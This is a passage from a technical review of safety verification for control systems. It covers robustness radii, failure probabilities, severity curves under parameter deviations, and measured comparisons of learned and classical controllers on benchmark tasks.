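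The lower and upper bounds of a bracket must refer to the same equations, specification, norm, starting states and run length. If they do and the lower bound still exceeds the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. This happened with the electric motor discussed earlier, where a disturbance within the published safe limit breaks the specification.

A proof can also replace the lower layer at a single setting. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for the design of a simulated quadrotor that must never rise above 1.4 metres and must stay above 0.9 metres after the first second. A gradient search looks for masses, dimensions and control gains that work for a finite sample of starting states, with time steps of one second. Reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state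 the system can reach, then checks all starting states and every moment between the steps. This rules out a missed trajectory, but only for that one parameter setting. Since infinitely many settings lie within any radius, a lower bound on the radius requires a calculation that covers a whole range of δ at once.

If Γ is proven to change by at most L per unit of distance, a proven value of 0.13 at one setting guarantees safety at every setting within 0.13/L of it. A black-box simulator doesn't provide L, and an L estimated from samples would miss a sudden drop like the one in the water tank.

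### From a radius to a failure probability

To turn a radius into a risk, an engineer needs a probability distribution for the deviations. Suppose that CarRun's true radius is 0.156 and that its two scaled deviations are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. The chance that a car's setting lies outside the safe ball is then

exp(−r²/2σ²) = exp(−4.87) ≈ 0.8 percent.

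The chance that a setting falls outside the ball is an upper limit on the chance that it is unsafe, because many settings outside the ball may be safe. If the boundary is a straight line at distance 0.156 and every setting beyond it is unsafe, the chance of an unsafe setting is Φ(−r/σ) = Φ(−3.12), or about 0.09 percent. If the only unsafe area is a small pocket, the chance is even lower.

The limit from the ball becomes much weaker as the number of parameters grows:

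| Parameters | Outside the ball | Beyond a straight boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 46% | 0.09% |

Both columns also depend heavily on σ. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the two-parameter figures to 30 and 5.9 percent. 0.156 is only an upper bound on CarRun's radius. If the true radius were 0.14, the chance of leaving the ball with σ at 0.05 would be 2 percent, so a risk limit calculated from a distance found by search may be too low.

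Structural engineers use the same geometry to estimate the reliability of bridges and buildings. They rescale the uncertain loads and strengths into independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1, then measure the distance from the mean to the nearest failure. This distance is the Hasofer–Lind reliability index β, which is 0.156/0.05 = 3.12 in the CarRun example. The usual first estimate of the failure probability is Φ(−β), which treats the boundary between safe and failing settings as straight. If the failing settings form a convex set, this estimate is an upper limit, because all the failing settings lie beyond a straight line through the nearest one. If the boundary curves around the nominal point, the estimate is too low, by a factor of about 8.5 for this β when the boundary is a full circle.

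The nearest failure in these units, which structural engineers call the design point, is also the most likely one, because the normal density falls with distance. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, search for the most likely failure directly. One of their test systems is a neural network that detects runways in images, which a simulator generates from two parameters, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The only output is whether the network misses the runway.

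Moss and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to these pass-or-fail results and use three rules to choose new simulations. The first favours settings where the prediction is uncertain, the second favours settings near the predicted boundary, and the third favours settings inside the predicted failure region. All three also favour conditions that are likely under a model of normal operation, but this preference fades over time in the first two, so the search eventually covers unlikely conditions too. Moss and colleagues then use the fitted Gaussian process to find the most likely failure and estimate the overall failure probability. They report more accurate estimates from orders of magnitude fewer samples, and say the method supplements the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. An error in the fitted boundary or in the model of normal operation would carry over into the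 estimate.

A larger radius doesn't always mean a lower risk. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, compare two controllers for a machine with transfer function q/(s − p), where p and q are uncertain and normally distributed. Controller A is K/(s + a), and the loop is stable as long as p is below both a and (K/a)·q. Controller B is a constant gain k, which requires only that p is below k·q. The margin is the largest change, allowed in both constants at once, that can't destabilise the loop. The index below follows from the paper's numbers:

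| Example | Controller | Margin | Reliability index | Chance of instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 17.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | B | 16.7 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 2 | A | 49.6 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | B | 46.4 | 5.0 | 0.00003% |

Controller A has the larger margin in both examples, but it is 112 times as likely to be unstable in the first and about 22,000 times in the second. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that designing for the worst case can be more dangerous than accepting a small risk. The reliability index suggests a narrower conclusion, that the problem lies in how the margin measures distance. The margin gives equal weight to equal changes in p and q, although the standard deviation of p is twice that of q. The reliability index measures the distance in standard deviations and ranks the controllers correctly in both examples.

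### Whether small deviations are likelier

Zhang and colleagues claim that small deviations are more likely, but they offer no measurements of real machines to support this. Whether the claim is true depends on the distribution.

Even when deviations are normally distributed around the nominal point, the claim is true only in the sense that a violation at one particular nearby setting is likelier than one at a particular distant setting. The probability density is highest at the nominal point, but a typical machine is not close to it, because far more of the parameter space lies at larger distances. With ten independent parameters and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each, only about 0.02 percent of machines have a total deviation below 0.05, and the most likely total deviation is 0.15.

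Real deviations also may not centre on the nominal point. Battery drain and wear, for example, usually push a parameter in one direction. If the average machine in the CarRun example has moved 0.1 towards the straight boundary at 0.156, the chance of a violation rises from 0.09 percent to 13 percent, although the radius is unchanged. To test the claim, an engineer would have to measure masses, friction and gains on many machines over their working lives.

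When only the general form of the distribution is known, the share of safe settings within each distance is more informative than the radius alone. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* calls this share, as a function of distance, the robustness function. For the two controllers of the scalar plant, within a distance s of the nominal gain, it is:

| Distance s | u = −0.5x | u = −x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93% | 100% |
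| 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 65% | 40% |

The stronger controller u = −x is better if gains stay within 1 of nominal, and the weaker one is better if they vary more. Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo proved a lower bound on the chance of safety that holds when the density of deviations depends only on distance from nominal and never increases with it. The chance that a machine within distance s is safe is then at least the lowest share of safe machines at any distance up to s. A battery that only drains breaks the assumption that density depends only on distance, because its deviations all go in one direction.

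Estimating the curve also takes relatively few simulations. Chen, Zhou and Aravena sample the largest distance first and reuse each sample at every smaller distance that contains it. On average, this takes fewer than 1 + d·ln λ times as many simulations as estimating a single point, where d is the number of parameters and λ is the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. With four parameters and a tenfold range of distances, this bound is about 10, however many points the curve has.

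### Shifts between distributions

An operator with many machines may care less about one machine's constants than about how far the whole distribution of conditions can move. The Wasserstein distance can measure this shift too, as the amount of probability that moves times how far it moves. If a parameter shifts by the full width of its range on one machine in a thousand, the distance is 0.001 of that width. The distance is the same if the parameter shifts by a thousandth of the range on every machine. The first shift could put one machine in a thousand deep inside an unsafe area, while the second is probably harmless. A limit on this distance therefore controls averages better than rare failures.

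*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) considers all distributions that share a given mean and covariance. For each distribution, the method averages the loss over the worst fraction ε of cases, then takes the highest of these averages. A system passes if this value is at most zero. Kishida applies the test to a linear system with a neural controller and calculates an ellipse of safe next states from the mean and covariance of the current state.

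Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the guarantee is much weaker. For a straight boundary 3.12 standard deviations from the mean, the test succeeds only if ε is at least 1/(1 + 3.12²), or 9.3 percent. This is the highest probability of crossing the boundary that any distribution with that mean and variance can have, and it is about a hundred times the normal distribution's 0.09 percent.

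Conformal prediction uses observed runs instead of a mean and covariance. If an engineer records the satisfaction values of 99 runs, the next run from the same source has at least a 95 percent probability of scoring at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. This requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the old and new runs carries no information. A change in the machine's physics between the recorded runs and deployment violates this requirement.

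Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, account for such a change by weighting each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability density in deployment to its density in training. They estimate this ratio from the distances to neighbouring trajectories in both data sets. In their experiments, which classified trajectories rather than controlled a machine, the weighting brought the error rate closer to its target. The guarantee is exact only if the weights are the true ratios and every kind of trajectory in deployment could also occur in training. The second condition fails if the training simulator has a single fixed mass, because a heavier machine can follow trajectories that the simulator never produces.

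If the engineer varies the constants in simulation and knows their distribution in the field, they can calculate the ratio directly. Wide sampling then wastes many runs. Suppose 10,000 simulations vary two constants uniformly, each over a range of width 1, and each constant has a standard deviation of 0.05 across machines in the field. The weighted sample is then equivalent to only about 314 independent runs drawn from the field distribution.

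### Deviations that no parameter represents

All of these calculations apply only to the parameters on the engineer's list, and even a complete list of physical constants may not be enough. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a linear model of a tank draining through an outlet has a coefficient proportional to 1/√H, where H is the liquid's height. As the tank empties, the coefficient grows without limit although no physical constant has changed, so no bounded range for the coefficient covers every possible height. They also prove that, for every controller in a broad linear class, some parameter value outside the assumed range makes the loop unstable.

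Chen and colleagues use this to argue for probabilistic design, since a worst-case guarantee holds only within the assumed range. But a probability distribution over the same list also leaves out anything that isn't on the list. For example, a normal distribution for p and q covers extreme values of both but doesn't cover a loose cable.

Faults that the simulator doesn't model can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that 99 percent of machines differ from the simulator only in the listed parameters and have a 0.09 percent chance of failure. The other 1 percent have some fault that the simulator lacks, and half of these fail. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.59 percent, and the unmodelled faults account for more than four fifths of it. Halving the risk from the listed parameters would lower the total only to about 0.54 percent.

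An engineer can allow for some missing effects by adding a general disturbance of known maximum size to the equations. Trials on real hardware don't require a list of possible deviations, because they include whatever deviations occur. The zero-failure formula also applies to these trials. If 300 independent runs on machines drawn at random from the fleet all pass, the probability of failure, including failures nobody thought to simulate, is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This holds only for the conditions of the trials, so runs in summer are no evidence about a cold battery in winter.

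## Size of deviation against severity of violation

The robustness radius does not distinguish between minor and severe violations. A car that drifts a centimetre over a line counts as a failure, as does one that leaves the road at full speed. If the environment may change by more than the radius, an engineer also needs to know how badly the controller would fail and how quickly the failures get worse as the change grows.

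The violations nearest the nominal point are usually slight. Suppose the worst-case satisfaction value Γ varies continuously with the parameters and is positive at the nominal point. Along the straight line from there to any violating setting, Γ takes every value between those at the two ends, including values just below zero. Every severe violation therefore has milder ones closer to the nominal point, and the worst violation usually lies well beyond the first. If Γ jumps, the first violation can already be severe.

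### The severity curve

The severity curve is the lowest worst-case satisfaction value within distance d of the nominal point:

Γ_min(d) = inf { Γ(δ) : ‖δ − δ₀‖ ≤ d }.

The lowest safety margin among all environment settings within distance d can never rise as d grows, because a larger distance adds settings without removing any. The robustness radius is the distance at which this margin falls below zero.

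In the scalar plant with the controller u = −0.5x, lowering the actuator's gain from 1 to 1 − d raises the largest possible error to 0.2/(1 − d). The limit is 0.5, so

Γ = 0.5 − 0.2/(1 − d).

Raising the gain by the same amount gives a smaller error, so for d below 1 this formula is also the severity curve.

A stronger controller, u = −1.125x, has the same radius of 0.6, but it fails first when the actuator is too strong, at a gain of 1.6. Its largest error at a gain of 1 + d is 0.1/(0.875 − 1.125d). The two severity curves are:

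| Distance d | u = −0.5x | u = −1.125x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| 0.75 | −0.30 | −2.70 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | no lower limit |
| 0.9 | −1.50 | no lower limit |

Both controllers have the same radius, but the stronger one has more margin inside it. Outside the radius, the stronger controller's curve falls more than twice as steeply at first, and from a distance of about 0.78 its loop is unstable, so the error can grow without limit. An engineer who is sure that the gain stays within 0.6 of nominal should prefer the stronger controller, but the weaker one is better if the gain might occasionally be off by 0.8.

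### Adding distance to severity

A search for violations that are both near and severe has conflicting objectives, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because reducing the distance tends to raise Γ. The simplest way to combine the two is to minimise a weighted sum,

F(d) = Γ(d) + w·d,

where a larger weight w penalises distance more. For the weaker controller, with d between 0 and 0.9, the results are:

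| Weight w | F at 0 | F at 0.6 | F at 0.9 | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 and 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The minimum of F is never at the safety boundary, 0.6, whatever the weight. Γ falls more steeply as d grows, which makes F concave, and a concave function on an interval has its minimum at one of the ends. The minimum is at the nominal point, where there is no violation, if the weight is above 2, and at the farthest setting allowed if the weight is below 2. The location of that farthest setting depends only on the range chosen.

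This is a known weakness of weighted sums. With several objectives, a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal solution. But *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that a Pareto-optimal solution is guaranteed to minimise the sum for some choice of weights only under a convexity condition. On a concave front, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a weighted sum finds only the extreme solutions. In the scalar plant, every gain from 1 down to 0.1 is Pareto-optimal, but a weighted sum can find only the two end points.

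If the severity curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening, a weight can put the minimum at the boundary. For the invented curve Γ = (1 − d)² − 0.16, the boundary is again at 0.6, and w = 0.8 puts the minimum there. A weight of 1 moves the minimum to 0.5, which is still safe, and a weight of 0.6 moves it to 0.7. The right weight equals the steepness of the curve at the boundary, which nobody knows before finding it.

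Zhang and colleagues blame this kind of score for the poor convergence of their one-layer search. Deviations that barely violate the specification score poorly, so the search moves away from them. In the scalar plant with w = 1, every violating setting at a distance between 0.6 and 0.8 scores worse than the safe nominal point. A search can still record a nearby violation as it passes through this range, which may be why the one-layer distances were often only moderately larger than the two-layer ones. On the water tank, the one-layer search did almost as well as the two-layer search, possibly because that controller's satisfaction value drops suddenly. The first violations beyond the drop are already severe, so they score well despite the penalty for distance.

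### Constraints, thresholds and Pareto sets

One remedy is to turn severity into a constraint. Zhang and colleagues pose the problem of minimising ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0. The minimum distance is the radius, whatever the shape of the curve, and it does not depend on how severe the violation is.

An engineer who can tolerate slight violations can set a severity threshold s and look for the nearest setting that exceeds it:

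r_s = inf { ‖δ − δ₀‖ : Γ(δ) < −s }.

For the limit |x| ≤ 0.5, this is the radius for the limit |x| ≤ 0.5 + s. With s = 0.5, the radius is 0.8 for the weaker controller and 0.69 for the stronger one, so this measure distinguishes two controllers that the ordinary radius does not. A negative s requires a safety margin. With s = −0.1, the error must stay at least 0.1 below the limit, and the weaker controller's radius shrinks to 0.5.

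An engineer can also constrain the distance. For example, if a data sheet limits the gain error to 0.7, minimising Γ within that limit gives one point on the severity curve.

An engineer can get the whole curve from a single search with NSGA-II, a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as near and at least as severe, and better on at least one of the two. In the scalar plant, for example, a gain of 0.4 (distance 0.6, Γ = 0) dominates a gain of 1.7 (distance 0.7, Γ = 0.38). NSGA-II puts the candidates that no other dominates in a first layer, removes them, and repeats the test on the rest to form each later layer. Candidates in earlier layers are more likely to survive. Within a layer, those with few close neighbours are more likely to survive, which spreads the results along the curve.

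The formulations answer different questions:

| Formulation | Question | u = −0.5x | u = −1.125x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest violation | How far can the gain drift before the error can exceed its limit? | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Severity threshold, s = 0.5 | How far before the error can exceed its limit by 0.5? | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Fixed distance, 0.7 | How severe can a violation be within 0.7 of nominal? | −0.17 | −0.64 |
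| Pareto set | How does severity grow with distance? | whole curve | whole curve |

The Pareto set contains the answers to all the other questions, but finding it requires candidates along the entire curve, so a small budget may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues included NSGA-II in their software as an option for the upper layer but reported no results for it. When only the radius matters, concentrating the budget near the boundary is more efficient.

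A different scalar score can also reach every point on the front. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses the weighted Chebyshev problem, which minimises the largest of the weighted objectives instead of their sum. For the weaker controller, shifting Γ so that its lowest value is zero gives the score max{v·d, Γ + 1.5}. The first term rises with distance and the second falls, so the minimum is where they cross. They cross at a distance of 0.6 when the weight v is 2.5 and at 0.68 when v is 2. But choosing the weight that puts the crossing at the boundary still requires knowing where the boundary is.

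The lower layer can overestimate Γ but never underestimates it, so an estimated severity curve lies on or above the true one.

### Smooth and abrupt decline

The 20 × 20 heat maps in the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues also show how quickly Γ falls between safe and unsafe settings. Γ often declined smoothly for classical controllers but changed more abruptly for learned ones. Under the learned cruise-control policy, it dropped suddenly where the maximum acceleration parameter was about 0.17, and under the learned cart-pole policy, it fluctuated locally.

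The hand-designed cart-pole controller is a counterexample, because its values stay at the maximum over a wide area and then drop abruptly at the edge. This may be partly because an upright pole is unstable. Once a controller can no longer correct a lean, the pole usually falls all the way, so there are few outcomes between a good run and a complete failure. A water tank has no such instability, so the learned controller's sudden drop there is harder to explain by the physics.

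The contrast between smooth and abrupt is a visual judgement, and Zhang and colleagues say that it needs further investigation. Only five of the systems they tested had a controller of each kind, with one trained policy per system. Each cell spans 5 percent of a parameter's range, so a steep but continuous decline can look like a jump. The lower-layer search could also create a false edge if it finds the worst trajectory in one cell and misses it in the next.

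If the pattern holds up, it matters for testing as well as for severity. At an abrupt edge, the radius for slight violations nearly equals the radius for severe ones, so loosening the specification barely increases the radius. Tests just inside the edge also give no warning, because the satisfaction value there may be as high as at the nominal point. If the decline is gradual, an operator who sees the margins shrinking can stop the machine before it fails. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing controllers that degrade gradually as deviations grow, and propose Lipschitz continuity as a way to express this.

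### Lipschitz bounds on degradation

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If Γ has this property, every setting within Γ(δ₀)/L of the nominal point is safe.

A value for L can come from the equations of the closed loop. Suppose that the next state changes by at most ℓ per unit of change in the current state, and by at most m per unit of change in the parameters. Let e_t be the gap at step t between the nominal trajectory and one at distance d, with the same start and the same disturbances. Then e₀ = 0 and

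e_{t+1} ≤ ℓ·e_t + m·d,

which gives, after T steps,

e_T ≤ m·d·(1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … + ℓ^(T−1)).

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) derives a bound of this form for changes in policy, and the same derivation works for changes in parameters. For a limit such as |x| ≤ 0.5, the satisfaction value cannot change by more than the largest gap, so L is m times the sum in brackets.

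This sum depends heavily on ℓ. With ℓ = 0.9, it never exceeds 10. Over a 500-step cart-pole run, it is 500 with ℓ = 1 and about 800 billion with ℓ = 1.05, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Stability can prevent this growth. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) compares two trajectories of the same machine from different starting states and shows that in an exponentially stable loop the gap must eventually shrink, even if ℓ is above 1. If the two trajectories have different parameters, the gap generally would not shrink to zero, but stability can keep it bounded if the loop remains stable at the changed parameters.

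The bound is also conservative because one constant has to cover the steepest part of the range. In the scalar plant with u = −0.5x, Γ is 0.3 at the nominal gain. The smallest constant valid out to a distance of 0.9 is 20, which certifies a radius of only 0.015. If the constant only has to be valid out to 0.45, it can be as low as 0.66, which certifies the full 0.45, three quarters of the true radius. The best range is therefore about as large as the radius the bound can certify, and finding it may take several attempts.

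The assumptions are most doubtful for controllers with abrupt edges. ℓ includes the policy's own sensitivity, and a cart-pole policy that can only push left or right has no finite Lipschitz constant, since a tiny change in the state can reverse the push. Contact causes a similar problem in the physics, because a foot that just clears a step and one that just catches it lead to very different motions. A ReLU network has a finite constant, but it may be so large that the bound certifies almost nothing. Lipschitz continuity alone doesn't guarantee a gentle decline, because a steep drop still satisfies the definition if L is large enough.

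Reinforcement learning has its own bounds for changed environments, but they concern the expected return. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), if the transition probabilities change by at most ε_P in total from any state and action, and the average rewards by at most ε_R, then the performance of any policy changes by at most

γR_max·ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε_P = 0.01, the first term is 99, although the highest possible return is only 100. In a deterministic simulator the bound is worse still. Even a tiny change in mass moves the next state to a slightly different place, and because ε_P measures only how much probability has moved, and not how far, it takes its maximum value of 2.

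*Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses Lipschitz assumptions to bound performance when the policy and the environment change together. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly bounds how much a fixed policy's expected return from a given state and action can differ between two environments. Neither bound limits how bad the worst trajectory can be.

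### Severity and harm

Even an exact severity curve describes harm only as well as the satisfaction value does. Rescaling the margins does not change the radius but can completely change the severity curve. Suppose a car exceeds its speed limit by 30 km/h at one setting, and its engine exceeds its rev limit by 100 revolutions per minute at another. In these units the satisfaction values are −30 and −100, so the engine's slight excess counts as the more severe violation.

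Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. A quantity with large numbers can mask the contribution of one with small numbers. Their search uses a bandit algorithm to learn from earlier results which part of a formula to work on next, and it copes well with changes of scale. This helps find violations but doesn't establish how many revolutions per minute are as harmful as 1 km/h.

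The satisfaction value also ignores duration. Take two invented trajectories of five steps with the limit |x| ≤ 0.5:

| Trajectory | Errors | Satisfaction value | Sum of excesses | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Lasting | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The brief violation is worse when measured by the satisfaction value, but the lasting one is worse when measured by the sum or the mean. If x is a motor's temperature above normal, the lasting violation may well do more damage, whereas if x is a car's distance from the centre of a narrow bridge, the brief one is more dangerous.

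In *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) score a signal by a sum over time instead of by its most critical moment. They designed the sum mainly for "eventually" formulas, to reward a controller for reaching its target early and staying there. In one example, two signals both have a satisfaction value of 1, but their cumulative values are 2.5 and 7.5. The method calculates positive and negative contributions separately because they would otherwise cancel. The positive version is zero for every violation, however severe, and no theorem connects the sign of the negative version to a violation. The method is therefore better for designing controllers than for measuring severity.

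Using the cumulative value as a design objective improved robustness to noise in one experiment. Haghighi and colleagues planned control inputs for a linear system that had to visit two regions repeatedly, then added random disturbances. The plan based on the cumulative value met the specification in 44.9 percent of runs, compared with 10.5 percent for the plan based on the ordinary value. With 328 and 273 simulations, the sampling error is several percentage points, not the 1 percent stated in the paper, but the difference between the two plans is much larger than this error.

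The mean version in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) is better suited to measuring severity. It first scales all signals to between −1 and 1, which reduces the problem of units, although the result still depends on the ranges chosen. When a trajectory breaks an "always" formula, its score is the average of the negative values over all time steps, with safe steps counting as zero. Up to a constant factor, this is the negative of the mean excess in the table. The score always has the same sign as ρ, so replacing ρ with it changes the severity curve but not the radius. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the approach to continuous-time signals.

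Averaging also understates brief violations in long runs. If the brief violation happened in a run of 500 steps instead of five, the mean excess would fall from 0.06 to 0.0006, although the event would be just as dangerous. A mean is a reasonable measure for wear or heat, but it is misleading for a collision.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for training. A cumulative budget suits fuel or total exposure, while limits on joint torque or ground force apply at every moment. Their method gives each step a probability of continuing that falls as the violation grows, and measures the overall chance of survival. They prove that this chance can stay fixed while the expected cumulative violation grows without limit. For example, suppose 99 percent of runs have no violations and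 1 percent accumulate a total violation G, with a survival chance of e^(−G). Raising G from 10 to 10,000 leaves overall survival at about 99 percent but raises the average violation from 0.1 to 100. Milosevic and colleagues therefore also plot the expected time a policy spends above each level of accumulated violation, which distinguishes these two cases.

Physical quantities are more informative when the possible harm is a collision. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, measures the safety of a simulated car merging into traffic by collisions, the smallest gap to other cars, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Traffic conditions switch during a run, and the study reports violations soon after a switch separately from peak risk and tail violations. Reporting them separately distinguishes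 a short burst of unsafe behaviour from a rare but extreme event.

Impact speed measures what the satisfaction value loses once two objects touch. Suppose that a car travelling at 20 metres per second begins to brake 30 metres from an obstacle and must stay at least 2 metres away from it. At full strength its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops in 25 metres. Weaker brakes have these effects:

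| Loss of braking | Smallest gap (m) | Satisfaction value | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.2 | none |
| 15% | 0.6 | −1.4 | none |
| 20% | 0 | −2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 0 | −2 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 0 | −2 | 10.6 |

The robustness radius is a braking loss of about 11 percent, where the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle falls to 2 metres. From a loss of about 17 percent, the car hits the obstacle. The satisfaction value then stays at −2 at any impact speed, because the gap cannot shrink below zero. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so it is seven times as high at a 40 percent loss as at a 20 percent loss. An engineer can keep the STL specification for the radius and set the severity threshold as an impact speed. For a limit of 8 metres per second, the threshold radius is a 30 percent loss of braking.

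## Measured radii of learned and classical controllers

Before replacing a classical controller with a learned one, an engineer can search for the smallest change in the environment that makes each controller violate its safety requirement, then compare the sizes of those changes. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for five control tasks. They also ran the search on two simulated cars for which they had only a learned controller.

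### The 2023 comparison

The classical controllers are of three types. A PID controller calculates its command from the current error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies the state by fixed gains that are optimal for a linear model of the machine. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands at every step but carries out only the first. The learned controllers are neural networks trained with five standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

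The table uses the searches that varied two parameters. Each controller had six such searches, three by CMA-ES and three by random sampling, with 100 deviations per search. The table gives the smallest normalised distance at which any of the six found a violation. The last column uses only the 300 random deviations. Because these cover the parameter range evenly, the share that caused violations estimates how much of the range is unsafe.

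| System | Safety requirement | Controller | Nearest violation found | Random deviations that violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | pole upright, cart near the centre | PID | 0.38 | 9% |
| | | learned | 0.26 | 22% |
| Lunar lander | limited tilt, close to the target as it descends | LQR | 0.03 | 24% |
| | | learned | 0.03 | 33% |
| Cruise control | safe distance to the car ahead | MPC | 0.64 | 0.3% |
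| | | learned | 0.11 | 18% |
| Water tank | level close to the desired one | PID | 0.06 | 36% |
| | | learned | 0.30 | 30% |
| Engine fuel control | air-to-fuel ratio close to its reference | PID | none | 0% |
| | | learned | none | 0% |
| CarCircle | car stays between two walls | learned | 0.10 | 33% |
| CarRun | car stays between two walls | learned | 0.14 | 29% |

An eighth system, a lane-keeping assistant, needed more computing than Zhang and colleagues could spend, so they left it out.

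They conclude from their heat maps that classical controllers have larger safe areas and reach higher satisfaction values, citing cart-pole, the lunar lander and cruise control as examples. The random samples support the claim about areas in all three tasks, and the difference is greatest in cruise control. If the nominal point is in the middle of the range, no setting is more than 0.71 away from it. The MPC controller's nearest violation is at 0.64, so it would then fail only near the corners, where both parameters are close to their limits.

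The water tank results contradict any general rule about the radius. The PID controller fails at a distance of 0.06, a fifth of the learned policy's 0.30. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the search, because all three CMA-ES runs on the PID controller found a violation within 0.08, while none of the six runs on the learned policy found one closer than 0.30. The unsafe shares of 36 and 30 percent are within sampling error of each other, so the two controllers seem to fail over areas of similar size, but the PID controller's unsafe area comes much closer to the nominal point. In the lunar lander, the nearest violations are equally close, and the learned policy has the larger unsafe area.

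### Search luck, training seeds and tuning

For the lunar lander's LQR controller, the smallest distance to a violation that Zhang and colleagues found was 0.03 when two parameters could vary and 0.10 when three could. Letting another parameter vary cannot enlarge the true radius, so unless the parameter ranges also changed, the three-parameter search of 600 deviations missed a violation at about 0.03. The learned policy's figure was 0.03 in both cases, so a reader who saw only the three-parameter results would conclude that the LQR controller's radius was about three times the learned policy's.

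Unequal search effort can bias a comparison in the same way. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues searched only learned controllers and found a CarCircle violation at a distance of 0.068, smaller than any found in 2023. Comparing their distances with the 2023 distances for classical controllers would make learned controllers look worse partly because they were searched longer.

Two runs of the same training program produce different policies, because the network starts from random weights and explores at random. Zhang and colleagues tested only one policy per task, so their results don't measure this variation. A driving study by Tomashevskiy, who trained every version of his policy with ten random seeds, gives a rough idea of its size. In one version, cars violated the safety conditions in 5.6 percent of steps after a change in traffic, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation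 between seeds of about 3 percentage points. If radii vary as much, the gap between 0.38 and 0.26 in cart-pole could be smaller than the gap between two networks trained with the same program.

The controllers also came from different sources. The MPC controller for cruise control and the PID controller for the water tank are from Matlab, the classical fuel controller is from Toyota, and the learned controllers for these three systems are from an earlier benchmark. The distances therefore partly reflect how much work engineers put into each design and what they designed it for.

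*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined how much unequal tuning can matter. The task is to fly a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers, along a curve through the air. In some experiments the quadrotor carries a rigid arm. The classical competitor is a geometric controller, which calculates the acceleration needed to correct the position and then tilts the vehicle to produce it. Four of the reinforcement learning papers they surveyed had compared a policy with a classical controller of this general kind, but as far as Kunapuli and colleagues could tell, none had optimised the classical controller for the task's objective.

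The learned policy and the geometric controller had the same reward function, training curves and information about upcoming waypoints. The policy learned from 200 million simulated steps, and an automatic optimiser set the geometric controller's eight gains. On the quadrotor with the arm, the policy scored 13.62 out of a possible 15. The geometric controller scored 13.49 with gains set by hand and 13.79 with optimised gains. The differences are small, but tuning alone changed which controller scored higher.

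The choice of parameter ranges also matters, because rescaling one parameter can change which of two controllers has the larger radius when their nearest violations lie in different directions. Zhang and colleagues say that comparing classical and learned controllers was not their main aim.

### Other comparisons under changed dynamics

Kunapuli and colleagues also tested both controllers on quadrotors with different physics. In one experiment, they drew the mass, the inertia and the ratio of thrust to weight at random from a 20 percent range around the nominal values. In another, they replaced motors that respond instantly with motors whose speed Ω lags behind the commanded speed Ω_d,

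dΩ/dt = (Ω_d − Ω)/τ,

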